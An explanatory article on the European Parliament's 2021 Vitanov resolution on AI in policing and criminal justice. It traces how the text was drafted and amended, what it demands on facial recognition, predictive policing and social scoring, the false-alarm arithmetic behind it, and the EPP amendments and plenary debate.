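# The European Parliament's 2021 Vitanov report on AI in criminal law and policing

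## What was the Vitanov report, and how did it come about?

The Vitanov report is the usual name for the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police*, a non-binding resolution on how police forces and courts in the European Union should use artificial intelligence (AI). Members adopted it on 6 October 2021. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian member of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), brought the text through Parliament's Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). The resolution is known for calling for a ban on police use of private facial recognition databases and a moratorium on facial recognition that identifies people, opposing the use of AI to predict who will commit a crime, and supporting a ban on the mass scoring of individuals.

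### What an own-initiative report can do

Most EU laws begin with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, but an own-initiative report begins in a parliamentary committee. The committee chooses a subject and drafts a motion, and the full Parliament votes on it. If adopted, the motion states Parliament's political position. It cannot change a law, require a police force to stop using a camera or compel the Commission to act, although the Commission does send a written response.

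Parliament can also request a legislative proposal through a stronger instrument, a report with formal recommendations to the Commission. It was preparing one on AI ethics at the same time. According to eucrim's *AI Reports Discussed in EP Committees*, the Spanish Socialist Ibán García del Blanco had drafted a complete regulation for it and proposed a European agency for AI. The policing report was the weaker kind. Its practical use was to settle a majority's position on police AI before Parliament voted on binding legislation.

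The rapporteur drafts such a report and leads the negotiations on it. The other political groups each appoint a shadow rapporteur to negotiate for them. For the Vitanov report, these included Dragoş Tudorache for the liberal Renew Europe group, Patrick Breyer of the German Pirate Party for the Greens, Cornelia Ernst for the Left and Tom Vandenkendelaere for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), then the largest group. Other committees may send opinions, which are short sets of suggestions that the lead committee can accept or reject.

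### The technologies in dispute

Facial recognition software converts a picture of a face into a set of numbers and measures how close that set is to others. In verification, it compares a traveller's live face with the photo in one passport and returns a yes or no. In identification, it compares one photo, such as a still from a robbery, with a database of many faces and returns a list of possible matches. Cameras can also do this live, checking every face in a street or station against a watchlist. The resolution calls this live use "detection", which is confusing because engineers use that word for finding a face in a picture. Live matching still ends in an identification, so a moratorium on systems with an identification function should cover it.

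When cameras scan crowds, even a small error rate can produce more false alerts than correct ones. Suppose a system checks 100,000 people at a station, ten of whom are on a watchlist, and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. Police receive about 100 false alerts and at most ten correct ones. Breyer proposed a general warning of this sort in his amendments, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Patrick BREYER related to 2020/2016(INI)*, and it remained in the final text.

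Predictive policing is the use of data analysis to forecast crime. Some software forecasts where crime is likely, for instance by using records of past burglaries to mark streets for patrol. Other software rates people, for instance by their past arrests or the groups they belong to. Both kinds of forecast depend on what police recorded earlier. Officers who patrol one district heavily record more crime there, which leads the software to mark that district for more patrols. Ernst wrote of a "ratchet effect" in an amendment that cited *Data-driven Policing* by Patrick Williams and Eric Kind (2019).

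Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or characteristics, usually so that an authority can treat them better or worse. For example, a city might deduct points for unpaid fines and for associating with disreputable people, then use the total to decide who gets a permit.

Clearview AI is an American company whose customers upload a photo of a stranger and get back matching pictures from the web. In the resolution, members said the company had illegally collected more than three billion pictures from social networks and other sites, including pictures of EU citizens. Someone who has never dealt with the police can therefore turn up in a police search. European use tended to begin with individual officers trying out the service. In February 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police after finding that officers had run searches without authorisation. The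 European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, had already said that police use of such a service would "likely not be consistent with the EU data protection regime".

### From the hearing to the first draft

In January 2020 the Commission backed away from a five-year ban on facial recognition in public spaces that it had been considering, according to Biometric Update's *EU no longer considering facial recognition ban in public spaces*. It published a White Paper on AI on 19 February, and LIBE held its hearing on AI in criminal law the next day. According to Wahl's *EP LIBE*, the discussion centred on facial recognition, risk assessment and predictive policing. Participants worried about poor data and algorithmic bias against ethnic groups, while panellists also expected AI to become more useful against terrorist financing.

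That same month a LIBE delegation visited the United States, where the police departments of New York City and Cambridge, Massachusetts, said they had phased out their predictive policing programmes and turned to community policing. This testimony was valuable to opponents of the technology because it came from former users.

Tudor Ciuhodaru, a Romanian Socialist who was rapporteur in the spring of 2020, wrote the first draft. As eucrim summarised it, Ciuhodaru saw great opportunities in AI for fighting certain types of crime, but wanted compulsory fundamental rights assessments before deployment, mandatory audits afterwards and a human responsible for every final decision. He also called for a moratorium on police facial recognition. Vitanov was already working on the file. All 18 of his amendments in Parltrack's *Activities of Petar VITANOV related to 2020/2016(INI)* also appear in Parltrack's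 *24 Amendments of Tudor CIUHODARU related to 2020/2016(INI)*. By the committee vote a year later, Vitanov was rapporteur.

A police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd in May 2020, and on 19 June Parliament adopted a resolution on the anti-racism protests that followed. When LIBE members tabled their amendments a month later, Breyer asked for a reference to that resolution and for a warning that racism in police forces would inevitably produce racist bias in AI findings. The negotiators accepted both but left out a recital by Ernst stating that Amazon, Microsoft and IBM had denied American police departments access to their facial recognition technology.

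### The opinions and the amendments

Parltrack, a website that archives Parliament's working documents, lists 348 amendments on the file: 204 in the civil liberties committee (LIBE), 76 in the legal affairs committee and 68 in the internal market committee.

Marcel Kolaja, a Czech member of the Greens group, was the rapporteur in the internal market committee. In his draft opinion, he proposed that police AI tools be open source, that they undergo a fundamental rights audit before use, and that authorities monitor only criminal suspects. The resolution contains a weaker version of the first proposal, recommending open-source software where possible.

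Angel Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian from the conservative ECR group, wrote the legal affairs committee's opinion, dated 14 September 2020. He was more favourable to the technology. In his draft, he welcomed expert advice in favour of a "proportionate use" of biometric recognition, which identifies people by bodily features. In his own amendments, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Angel DZHAMBAZKI related to 2020/2016(INI)*, he wrote that facial recognition might have great potential for the police, but should be used only when clearly warranted and not as the standard.

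Breyer was a shadow rapporteur in that committee too. He tried to replace the welcome with a ban on any biometric processing by law enforcement that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces. He tabled the same ban in LIBE in July, and it succeeded there. The negotiators softened only his accompanying demand that the Commission stop funding certain biometric research, changing it from research that "could contribute" to mass surveillance to research likely to result in it.

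Parliament as a whole had taken a more cautious position in the meantime. In January 2021 it voted 364 to 274, with 52 abstentions, to adopt a report by Gilles Lebreton, a French member of the far-right Identity and Democracy group. According to Biometric Update's *New European Parliament guidelines for AI and facial recognition invite moratorium consideration*, members invited the Commission to assess the consequences of a moratorium on facial recognition and, depending on the results, to consider one.

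### What changed between 2020 and 2021

Committee negotiators usually merge competing amendments into compromise texts before the vote. The compromises on this report date from 24 June 2021, and Patrick Breyer (2021) published them on his website. On facial recognition, they are milder than the first draft in one respect and stricter in several others.

Ciuhodaru had asked for a moratorium on facial recognition systems for law enforcement in general. The compromise covers only systems that identify people. It allows verification at border gates to continue if the authorities can mitigate its adverse effects, and police may still use identification software to identify crime victims. A stricter amendment, which failed, would have imposed a permanent prohibition in public spaces, schools and places of care.

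The conditions for lifting the moratorium became stricter. Under the first draft, it was to last until technical standards complied with fundamental rights, results were non-discriminatory and the public trusted that the technology was necessary and proportionate. Tudorache's rewording, recorded in Parltrack's *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2020/2016(INI)*, required empirical evidence instead of public trust and added a legal framework with strict safeguards and democratic control. A government can try to win trust with a publicity campaign, but evidence of necessity requires studies, which may not show that the technology is needed.

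The negotiators also added outright bans. Tudorache supplied the one on private databases, and the statement that Clearview AI's pictures came from illegal scraping echoes Breyer. Ernst proposed the ban on automated recognition of gait, voice, DNA and similar features in public spaces. Her amendment, in Parltrack's *Activities of Cornelia ERNST related to 2020/2016(INI)*, also called for an EU-wide ban on live facial recognition by police. The negotiators dropped that part, so the final text permanently prohibits the less common technologies but places only a moratorium on facial recognition, which police most wanted.

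The text on predictive policing became stricter as drafting went on. The first draft only listed it among tools in use. One member then proposed a paragraph acknowledging that prediction lets police work "more effectively and proactively", but warning that it finds correlations and cannot explain causes. The compromise kept only the warning. Ernst wanted a ban on behavioural predictions with significant effects on people, while Tudorache proposed that Parliament should "oppose" their use by law enforcement. The text uses Tudorache's verb, but its list of forbidden grounds is nearly as open-ended as Ernst's and extends to location.

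The American evidence changed in the editing. Breyer had written that audits in Chicago and Los Angeles proved the "discriminatory impact and practical failure" of those cities' prediction programmes, and that New York and Cambridge had dropped their programmes because they were ineffective. The compromise omits Chicago and Los Angeles and reads as if the New York and Cambridge police had given all of these reasons themselves. The members may have heard more on their visit than Breyer first wrote down, but the compromise repeats his phrase about the audits word for word, which suggests that the drafters merged two separate findings.

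LIBE adopted the report on 29 June 2021 by 36 votes to 24, with 6 abstentions, and tabled it on 13 July as document A9-0232/2021. Paulic noted in *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities* that the full Parliament was due to take it up in September, but the plenary debate took place on 4 October.

### The Commission's proposal and the regulators' reply

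On 21 April 2021, after the members had tabled their amendments but before they voted, the Commission proposed the AI Act, a binding regulation for the whole EU. The proposal would prohibit police from using live ("real-time") remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, except to find specific victims such as missing children, avert an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or trace suspects of serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority would normally have to approve each use beforehand. Police could still identify people from recordings and use software that assesses a person's risk of offending, but both would be "high-risk" uses subject to extra duties. Amnesty International objected that the proposal would still let police run non-live facial recognition on CCTV images.

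In June, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, replied with a joint opinion asking for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces. The ban would cover features including faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA and voice, and would apply in any context, to companies as well as police.

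eucrim's *EP Resolution on AI in Criminal Law and Policing* places Parliament's resolution after these two documents, although the list of references at its head includes neither. The LIBE text falls between them. Its moratorium reaches recorded as well as live images and has a single exception, for victims, so it is considerably stricter than the Commission's proposal. Yet it leaves open a return of facial recognition once the conditions are met, which the data protection authorities had ruled out for public places. A member who thought the committee had gone too far could point to the Commission's exceptions, and one who thought it too timid had the regulators' opinion to cite.

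## What did the resolution ask for, and on what grounds?

The resolution has 17 lettered recitals, which give reasons, and 36 numbered paragraphs, which state Parliament's positions. Members accepted that AI could help police fight money laundering, terrorist financing and online child abuse (recital H), and they praised software that searches case law (paragraph 5). They objected to particular uses, some more strongly than others.

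### The main demands

The table gives the European Parliament's position on the six uses that drew most attention.

| Paragraph | Use | Position | End date or exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | AI predictions about which individuals or groups will commit crimes | "opposes" | None |
| 26 | Automated recognition of gait, voice, DNA and other features in public places | Calls for a permanent prohibition | None |
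| 27 | Police facial recognition that identifies people | Calls for a moratorium | Ends on four conditions; exempts the identification of crime victims |
| 28 | Police use of private facial recognition databases | Calls for a ban | None |
| 31 | Police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public places | Calls on the Commission to implement a ban | None |
| 32 | Mass-scale scoring of individuals with AI | Supports an expert group's call for a ban | None |

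TNW's *EU Parliament calls for ban on predictive policing* (2021) overstated the resolution, which "opposes" predictive policing. That word only records disapproval, whereas a call for a ban asks someone to legislate.

Paragraph 24 also objects only to attempts "to identify people likely to commit a crime", although it mentions location data. A map that marks streets at risk of burglary does not do this, and the Brennan Center's *Predictive Policing Explained* (2020) describes such maps as the most widely practised form of prediction. Members said only that police should not intervene on a prediction alone. A police force could also deny that its software is AI, since most of the systems in Statewatch's *New technology, old injustice* use classic statistical methods.

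The proposed ban on police use of private facial recognition databases overlaps with the moratorium, since people search Clearview AI's pictures to identify someone. But the ban would outlast the moratorium and, unlike it, has no exception for identifying victims. Read literally, it would stop a detective from using such a service to identify an abused child. Members also wanted governments to make police disclose whether they use Clearview AI or an equivalent.

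The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission had set up, had recommended against mass scoring. In paragraph 32, members endorsed that recommendation, which could apply to private companies. They added their own view, about public authorities alone, that large-scale "normative citizen scoring" by those authorities is incompatible with fundamental rights.

### Faces, other features and mass surveillance

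Reports of the vote often conflated paragraphs 26, 27 and 31. Agence Europe titled its report *European Parliament calls for permanent ban on facial recognition in public spaces*. Inside Privacy (2021), a law firm's blog, began with a ban on police facial recognition in public and only later listed the conditions for ending it. eucrim dropped the word "other" from paragraph 26, which made the permanent prohibition seem to cover all human features. Rogal (2021), in *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance*, was more careful and described a ban "at least in the form of mass surveillance in public spaces".

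Paragraph 25 is about faces, and paragraph 26 covers "other human features, such as gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice". The two form a single compromise in the compromise texts of the European Parliament (2021), so the missing word "other" means other than the face. Paragraph 27 then begins "Calls, however, for a moratorium". Members would have had no reason to suspend facial identification if they had just banned it permanently.

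The moratorium lasts until four conditions hold:

1. Technical standards fully comply with fundamental rights.
2. Results are free of bias and discrimination.
3. The law provides strict safeguards against misuse, with strict democratic control and oversight.
4. There is empirical evidence that deployment is necessary and proportionate.

Members did not say who would judge whether these conditions are met, and they set no review date. The fourth condition is also difficult to meet in practice, because police cannot use a system to show that they need it while they are barred from deploying it. The evidence would have to come from trials or from countries without a moratorium.

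In paragraph 31, members called for a ban on police processing of any biometric data, "including facial images", that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible places, and they set no conditions for lifting it. They asked the Commission to use infringement proceedings if necessary. These allow the Commission to take a member state to court for breaking EU law, so they help only where existing law already forbids the practice. Paragraph 6 refers to a "legal requirement to prevent mass surveillance", so members evidently thought existing law did forbid it, at least in part.

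Suppose police park a camera van outside a stadium and compare every passing face with a watchlist. Paragraph 26 would not apply, because it covers features other than faces. Paragraph 27 would bar police from using the van for now. If governments later met the four conditions, police could use it only if this did not amount to mass surveillance, a term the resolution does not define.

Paragraph 31 calls for a ban on biometric processing by police that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces. On a broad reading, this covers a van with live facial recognition, because the van processes everyone's face, including those of people suspected of nothing. Recital Q supports this reading, since members wrote there that criminal law reacts to offences "without assuming that all people are dangerous". On a narrow reading, a short deployment with a small watchlist is not mass surveillance, especially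 if the system deletes the faces that do not match. Paragraph 30 supports the narrow reading. In it, members gave facial recognition in public places as an example of a use whose implications vary with its purpose, context and scope. They also asked for extra requirements on biometric identification, which would make little sense if it were already forbidden. The resolution therefore suspends live facial recognition, and permanently bans it only if the broad reading is right. Police looking for a kidnapped child could rely on the exception for victims in paragraph 27, but they would still have to comply with paragraph 31.

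### The less noticed demands

Several other paragraphs concern how police and courts buy, check and disclose their software:

- Paragraph 16 calls for a ban on AI that proposes judicial decisions. Breyer had wanted to forbid AI assistance to judges altogether, according to his amendments in Parltrack. The narrower wording leaves room for the search tools that members praised.
- Under paragraph 17, police and courts could buy only systems whose algorithms and logic they and independent auditors can inspect. Vendors could not keep them closed as proprietary.
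- Paragraph 20 calls for a compulsory fundamental rights impact assessment before any deployment, with civil society taking part and as much of the result as possible made public.
- Paragraph 21 calls for regular audits by an independent authority once a system is running, if it could significantly affect people's lives. The results would go into public registers.
- Paragraph 29 concerns the Prüm Decision, under which police forces in different member states search one another's DNA, fingerprint and vehicle data. The Commission was studying whether to add facial images. Members urged it not to without solid scientific evidence of how reliable faces are in forensic work, compared with DNA and fingerprints.
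- Paragraph 31 also asks the Commission to stop funding biometric research, deployment or programmes likely to result in indiscriminate mass surveillance in public spaces. Members were worried about iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded "smart lie-detection system" that interviewed travellers by webcam and analysed 38 "microgestures". Hungary, Latvia and Greece had hosted the tests.
- Paragraph 33 asks governments to list the tools their police and courts use, with the purpose and maker of each. The authorities should also publish the tools' false positive and false negative rates.

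### The argument from false alarms

Recital M warns that false alerts can far outnumber correct ones, so error rates matter. The false positive rate is the share of people not on the watchlist whom the system flags.

In the earlier station example, ten of the 100,000 passers-by are wanted and the false positive rate is 0.1%. If the system detects 90% of the wanted people, police get 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. An officer who acts on an alert will therefore be wrong about eleven times in twelve, although the system correctly ignores 99.9% of the people who are not wanted.

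The main cause is that wanted people are rare. If the same crowd contained 1,000 of them, the system would produce 900 correct alerts and only 99 false ones. With ten, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 for correct and false alerts to be equal in number. Operators can lower that rate by requiring a closer match, but the system then misses more wanted people.

The recital is right about scanning crowds for a few people, unless the error rate is extremely low. It applies less directly when a detective searches a database with one photo from a robbery, because the detective expects a list of candidates and has time to check them. The danger here is that the robber is not in the database and the software returns lookalikes.

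Better software weakens the argument about errors, but not the objections of principle. In paragraph 9, members asserted a right "not to be identified at all" unless the law requires it for compelling public interests. A system that made no mistakes would infringe that right more than a faulty one, because it would correctly identify more people.

### Did crime fall because two cities dropped predictive policing?

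Paragraph 24 relies on an account from the New York City and Cambridge police. It says they told visiting members in February 2020 that they had given up predictive policing for community policing because of "a lack of effectiveness, discriminatory impact and practical failure". Members added that this "has led to a decline in crime rates". Breyer's original amendment suggests that the police may have cited only the lack of effectiveness.

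Brennan Center's *NYPD Predictive Policing Timeline* (2021) draws on records that the centre, a legal research and advocacy group, obtained by suing the New York City Police Department (NYPD). The department began using its own forecasting algorithms in 2013, and in 2016 it tested three companies' products against one another. Each company had to mark five boxes, 300 feet on a side, for every precinct, shift and type of crime. One of them, PredPol, complained that the NYPD's fixed grid reduced its accuracy, and it left before the trial ended. The NYPD kept its own system. Those forecasts were about places, so New York, Parliament's leading example, used a practice that the last clause of paragraph 24 does not oppose.

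The date when New York stopped using predictive policing is harder to establish. In April 2020, two months after the visit, the Brennan Center still described the algorithms as in use, though it relied on a 2017 paper by police staff. New York's first directory of algorithms, in Thamkittikasem's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting* (2020), lists facial recognition, a gunshot detector and Patternizr, which links similar past crimes, as police tools, but no forecasting tool. However, the city required reports only on tools that used AI techniques or personal data, and the NYPD's forecasting method, which its internal slides described as "simple weighting algorithms", may not have qualified. In February 2025 a deputy commissioner, Michael Gerber, told the City Council that the department did not use AI for predictive policing, according to citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's use of artificial intelligence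 and predictive policing* (2025). His statement supports what the members heard, but does not establish when the programme ended or why.

The claim of ineffectiveness is no easier to check. In the same slides, the NYPD rated its method more accurate than ordinary maps of recent crime for shootings and for every major crime except rape, which it left out. In one comparison, the share of complaints that fell inside ten marked boxes rose from 3.2% to 7.2%. But an accurate forecast is useless if sending officers to the marked boxes prevents no crime. Outsiders could not test whether this prevented crime because, as an NYPD official stated under oath in 2019, the system did not store its past predictions.

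Less is known about Cambridge. *Detecting Patterns of Crime with Series Finder* describes its best-documented tool, Series Finder, which Wang, Rudin and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with two members of the Cambridge police. The tool is used to investigate past offences, starting from a few crimes and looking for others that the same person or group may have committed. In City of Cambridge (2013), the head of the police crime analysis unit still described regular use as a possibility. An earlier Cambridge Police Department document mentions "more advanced predictive analysis" in the department's bulletins. It is unclear which of these, if either, the police later dropped.

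The figures do not support the claim that dropping prediction reduced crime. Serious crime in Cambridge was already 55% below its 1990 level in 2013, according to Cambridge Police Department's *Cambridge 2013 Serious Crime Review* (2014). City of Cambridge (2020) reported that serious crime fell for seven years in a row, rose slightly in 2018 and reached a record low in 2019. It rose 8% in 2020, largely because of thefts that City of Cambridge's *Cambridge 2020 Serious Crime Review* (2021) linked to the pandemic.

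Major crimes in New York fell from about 107,200 in 2014 to 96,200 in 2019, according to NYPD's *Significant Surge in Shootings and Murders Amid the Ongoing COVID-19 Outbreak* (2021). The department was using forecasts for at least part of that period. In February 2020, when the members visited, crime was 22.5% higher than a year earlier, according to Fox 5 New York's *New York City sees surge in major crime* (2020), and police blamed changes to criminal justice law. Over 2020 as a whole the total fell by 0.7%, but murders rose by 45% and shootings nearly doubled. Showing that community policing caused a decline would require knowing when each programme ended and comparing the city with similar ones that kept theirs, which paragraph 24 does not do.

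The evidence against predicting who will offend was better, but the negotiators had cut the names of the cities it came from. Chicago kept a "heat list" of people it thought likely to shoot someone or be shot. RAND, a research institute, found an early version ineffective, according to the Brennan Center, and a legal dispute revealed that the list included everyone arrested or fingerprinted in the city since 2013. Chicago shelved it in January 2020. Los Angeles closed its LASER programme in 2019 after an audit found inconsistencies in how police chose people and kept them in the system. Santa Cruz, an early adopter, banned predictive policing by law in 2020, and its police chief told the Los Angeles Times (*Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing*, 2020) that the approach had served "to do purely enforcement".

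### Unequal error rates in face recognition

In paragraph 9, members stated as fact, without citing a study, that many identification technologies "disproportionately misidentify and misclassify" racialised people, some ethnic communities, LGBTI people, children, the elderly and women.

The most thorough evidence then available largely supported these claims. In December 2019, Patrick Grother and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 algorithms on about 18 million photos. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to a hundred. In American police photos, they were highest for Native Americans and also elevated for Black and Asian people. Women had more false matches than men, and children and elderly people had more than people of other ages. Rates of missed matches varied less between groups. But the algorithms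 differed greatly, and some of the most accurate ones had similar false positive rates across groups when searching a database. The tests did not sort people by sexual orientation or gender identity, so they cannot support the claim about LGBTI people.

When false positive rates differ between groups, false alarms affect some people more than others. In the illustrative crowd of 100,000, suppose a tenth of the people belong to a group with a false positive rate of 1%, while the rate for everyone else stays at 0.1%. The system would produce about 100 false alerts for that group and about 90 for the other 90,000 people.

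Police were still using software with gaps of this size in 2025. That December, the British Home Office published tests by the National Physical Laboratory of the algorithm used to search the UK's national police database. At one of the lower matching thresholds, searches produced false positives for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that could run without statistically significant bias. The same laboratory had tested the live facial recognition system of London's Metropolitan Police in 2023 and found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the stricter settings, though Black people had more false matches at looser ones. A police force's choice of threshold can therefore affect whether a system meets the moratorium's second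 condition, and Parliament did not ask police in paragraph 33 to publish separate error rates for each group.

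## Why did the EPP oppose it, and how did Parliament vote?

When the report reached the full Parliament in October 2021, the centre-right EPP proposed changes to only three of its 36 paragraphs, those on predicting crime, facial recognition and mass surveillance. Parliament rejected all three changes, then adopted the resolution by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions.

### The three amendments

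The table shows the main wording of each amendment, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *MEPs approve report opposing certain uses of AI by police* (2021), beside the committee's text.

| Paragraph | Committee's text | EPP's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Opposes AI predictions about who will commit crimes | Police should use prediction with "the utmost caution", once safeguards to eliminate bias are in place |
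| 27 | A moratorium on facial recognition that identifies people, until four conditions hold | Better technical standards and stronger democratic oversight, without a moratorium |
| 31 | A ban on biometric processing that leads to mass surveillance in public places, and no more funding for research likely to result in it | Mass surveillance allowed when "strictly necessary for very specific objectives", with prior judicial authorisation and limits of place and time; no more funding only where the surveillance would be inconsistent with EU and national law |

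The EPP's amendment on facial recognition kept much of the committee's vocabulary, including technical standards, democratic control, necessity and proportionality, all of which appear among the committee's conditions for ending the moratorium. Under the committee's text, governments would have to meet these conditions before police could use the software, while the EPP's would let police keep using it as governments worked towards them.

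The amendment on prediction is stricter than it sounds, because a force that cannot show that its safeguards "eliminate" bias would have to stop using such software. But the quoted wording does not assign anyone to check. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, wrote that telling police to use the utmost caution did "not sound like an adequate plan to protect our rights".

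The EPP's position on mass surveillance was close to the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. In the debate, Tomislav Sokol, a Croatian EPP member, wanted to limit facial recognition in public places to the purposes the Commission had listed, such as searching for a missing child. But the Commission presented its proposal as a prohibition with exceptions and denied that it amounted to mass surveillance. The EPP kept the term "mass surveillance" and said when it should be legal, so its opponents could accuse it of explicitly permitting mass surveillance.

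The amendment also suggests that the EPP read paragraph 31 broadly, as a ban that covers live facial recognition, because the group would have had less need for an exception on the narrow reading. The other side also read it broadly. Marcel Kolaja of the Greens told the plenary that the report called for a ban on facial recognition in public space.

Parltrack lists roll-call votes on these three amendments, on two parts of paragraph 6 and on the whole text. No amendment would have changed paragraph 28, on private face databases, or paragraph 32, on mass scoring, and Sokol called for a ban on social scoring. The EPP also did not try to change paragraph 26's permanent ban on recognising people by gait, voice and similar features. If all three amendments had passed, the resolution would have banned police from recognising passers-by by their walk but allowed them to use face recognition with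 a judge's approval.

### The debate of 4 October

Members debated the report on a Monday evening, the day before the vote. According to the verbatim record of the European Parliament (2021), Tom Vandenkendelaere, who had negotiated for the EPP, asked members not to "get trapped in focusing on certain AI applications and tools". He wanted them to judge each use in context, asking whether it was necessary, proportionate, limited in time and place, and open to democratic oversight. He said facial recognition in public spaces could pass this test if it respected fundamental rights and left no room for bias, and that some uses would need legal authorisation beforehand. He also said it was "too easy" to argue for bans without considering what police officers deal with on the ground.

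The report gives this argument some support. Software that scans a crowd can also identify an abused child in a seized photo, and the committee had exempted the identification of victims from its moratorium. Lawmakers who ban a tool have to anticipate each use they want to exempt.

Petar Vitanov, the rapporteur, replied that a faulty technology stays faulty "no matter who uses it and for what purposes". Brando Benifei, the Italian Socialist who was leading Parliament's work on the AI Act, argued that neither human supervision nor error-free data could make decisions based on crime prediction compatible with constitutional guarantees, even if the authorities could reverse them later.

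Benifei also asked who would judge these systems. The Commission's proposal relied on developers to assess their own systems before selling them, and he expected supervisors to find violations only after the damage was done. This is a serious problem for Vandenkendelaere's approach, because a proportionality test protects people only if someone independent applies it before police start using the system.

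#### Criminals with better tools than the police

Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member, warned that criminals would benefit from AI if police were not allowed to use it against them. AI could help the EU's 1.5 million police officers find fugitives, forecast criminal activity and detect counterfeit goods and money.

Ylva Johansson, the Commissioner for home affairs, made the same case with examples. Gunmen had shot the Dutch journalist Peter R. de Vries that summer, and police used advanced camera systems and a fragment of the getaway car's registration number to catch the suspects within the hour. In one German state, police had seized 3,000 terabytes of data in child sexual abuse investigations in a year. An officer viewing one picture a second, eight hours a day, would need more than 2,000 years to review it. Police had also captured hundreds of millions of messages from EncroChat and Sky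 ECC, encrypted phone services popular with criminals, and from Operation Trojan Shield.

These examples show that police need software to handle large amounts of data, but most of them have little to do with the disputed paragraphs. Tracing a car by its number plate after a shooting involves neither biometrics nor crime prediction. Software can sort seized pictures without identifying anyone. Under the moratorium, police could still use facial recognition to identify the victims but not the abusers, so Johansson's example does count against the moratorium in that respect.

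Fabienne Keller, a French member of the liberal Renew Europe group, said that facial recognition had helped investigators identify, locate and arrest suspects after the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015. The moratorium would forbid this, since it covers recorded images and exempts only the identification of victims. Vitanov did not respond to this point in his closing speech.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, questioned whether the technology would do what the EPP hoped. She said AI was "not a quick solution to fight crime or terrorism", an AI camera would not detect radicalisation, and automation could not replace police funding and community workers. This is a fair answer to the broader promises, but not to Keller's case, in which police already knew what they were looking for. Her argument was weaker when she repeated the resolution's unsupported claim that dropping predictive policing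 had lowered crime, and she named Boston where the resolution had named neighbouring Cambridge.

#### Would a judge's permission be enough?

Javier Zarzalejos, a Spanish EPP member, opposed absolute prohibitions and preferred safeguards, especially the requirement for prior judicial authorisation in his group's amendments. Courts already control other intrusive powers, such as house searches and telephone taps, in this way. This is the EPP's best argument, because the safeguard is specific and would still let police look for a kidnapped child.

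The comparison is imperfect because a search warrant normally concerns a particular place or person, while a camera looking for one suspect in a station has to process the faces of everyone who walks past. Cornelia Ernst, who had negotiated for the Left, therefore wanted to ban all surveillance without specific grounds, but she accepted limited use of facial recognition in strictly regulated cases.

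Benifei and Kolaja were worried about the judges, because judicial authorisation adds little protection if a government controls its courts. Benifei asked members to think of places that cared less about the separation of powers, and wanted to delete the exceptions from the Commission's proposed ban. Kolaja said that facial recognition in public would give oligarchs more tools to persecute journalists, two of whom had been murdered in the EU that year.

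Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, said that civil rights were not negotiable and called mass surveillance by automatic facial recognition a "No-Go". She accused the EPP of putting its dreams of surveillance above fundamental rights.

Johansson agreed that there was "no room for mass surveillance" in the EU, but thought that existing data protection law and the Commission's proposal were enough to prevent it. She said that experts had to confirm every possible match before anyone acted on it, and that AI was not allowed to decide on an arrest. This answered van Sparrentak's scenario of police bursting into someone's house because a computer had flagged them, but not the objection Vitanov had raised at the start, that people lose their anonymity in public. He feared that people would stop joining strikes and demonstrations if cameras could recognise everyone in the crowd, and having experts reject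 false matches would not prevent that.

#### Algorithms against human decisions

Eugen Jurzyca, a Slovak member of the conservative ECR group, wanted honest comparisons of how well people and algorithms make decisions, and thought authorities should then choose whichever does better. He cited New Jersey's reform of pre-trial detention as a success. In 2017, the state largely replaced cash bail with a system in which judges consult a risk score.

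Jurzyca's proposal points to a weakness in the case for bans, since officers and judges make biased decisions too. New Jersey's results are hard to use as evidence for it because the state changed its bail rules when it introduced the score, and either change could explain an improvement. He also overstated the report's scope by saying it would ban AI wherever it could have legal effects on individuals. The report's general rule is that a human must make such decisions, and it calls for outright bans only on particular uses.

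Vitanov argued that systems that profile people as criminals before they have done anything undermine the presumption of innocence. He asked members to imagine telling a single mother in a poor neighbourhood that her children were potential criminals "only because the AI says so". On this view, better accuracy would not fix the main wrong, which is to treat someone as a suspect because of what similar people have done.

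#### Objections on discrimination, and doubts among the liberals

Angel Dzhambazki, who had written the legal affairs committee's opinion, praised Vitanov's work but objected to paragraph 9, which deals with unequal error rates. He asked whether anyone supposed that AI was racist, misogynist and hostile to LGBTI people. The paragraph makes no such claim, and software can misidentify Black women more often than white men without being hostile to them.

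Zarzalejos had a different doubt about the American examples. He said the racist biases in them did not seem to lie in the algorithms. The code may be free of bias, but the forecasts can still be based on biased arrest records.

Renew Europe supported the report, but its members took different positions in the debate. Karen Melchior, a Danish member, called predictive profiling a weapon of mass destruction. Dragoş Tudorache, who had helped write the moratorium's strict conditions, also wanted investment in the technology "until it is good enough to serve our values". Maite Pagazaurtundúa, a Spanish member, had personal doubts about the moratorium and would have allowed facial recognition under strict judicial control, but she still thought the report was the right basis for further work.

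According to the record, Vitanov closed by urging members "not to reject all of the amendments tabled". This was evidently a slip, since he then said the amendments would significantly alter the spirit of the report.

### The open letters

Vitanov stated his position more clearly in writing. He and 24 other members signed *Vote today, to stop a future of biometric mass surveillance in Europe!* (Breyer, Vitanov, Ernst and colleagues, 2021), a letter asking Parliament to reject the amendments. The letter lists 13 signatories as Greens, five as Socialists, two as liberals and one as a member of the Left, and the other four belonged to no group. The signatories called the EPP's procedural requirements a "fig leaf" for mass surveillance and warned of a terrible precedent for the negotiations on the AI Act.

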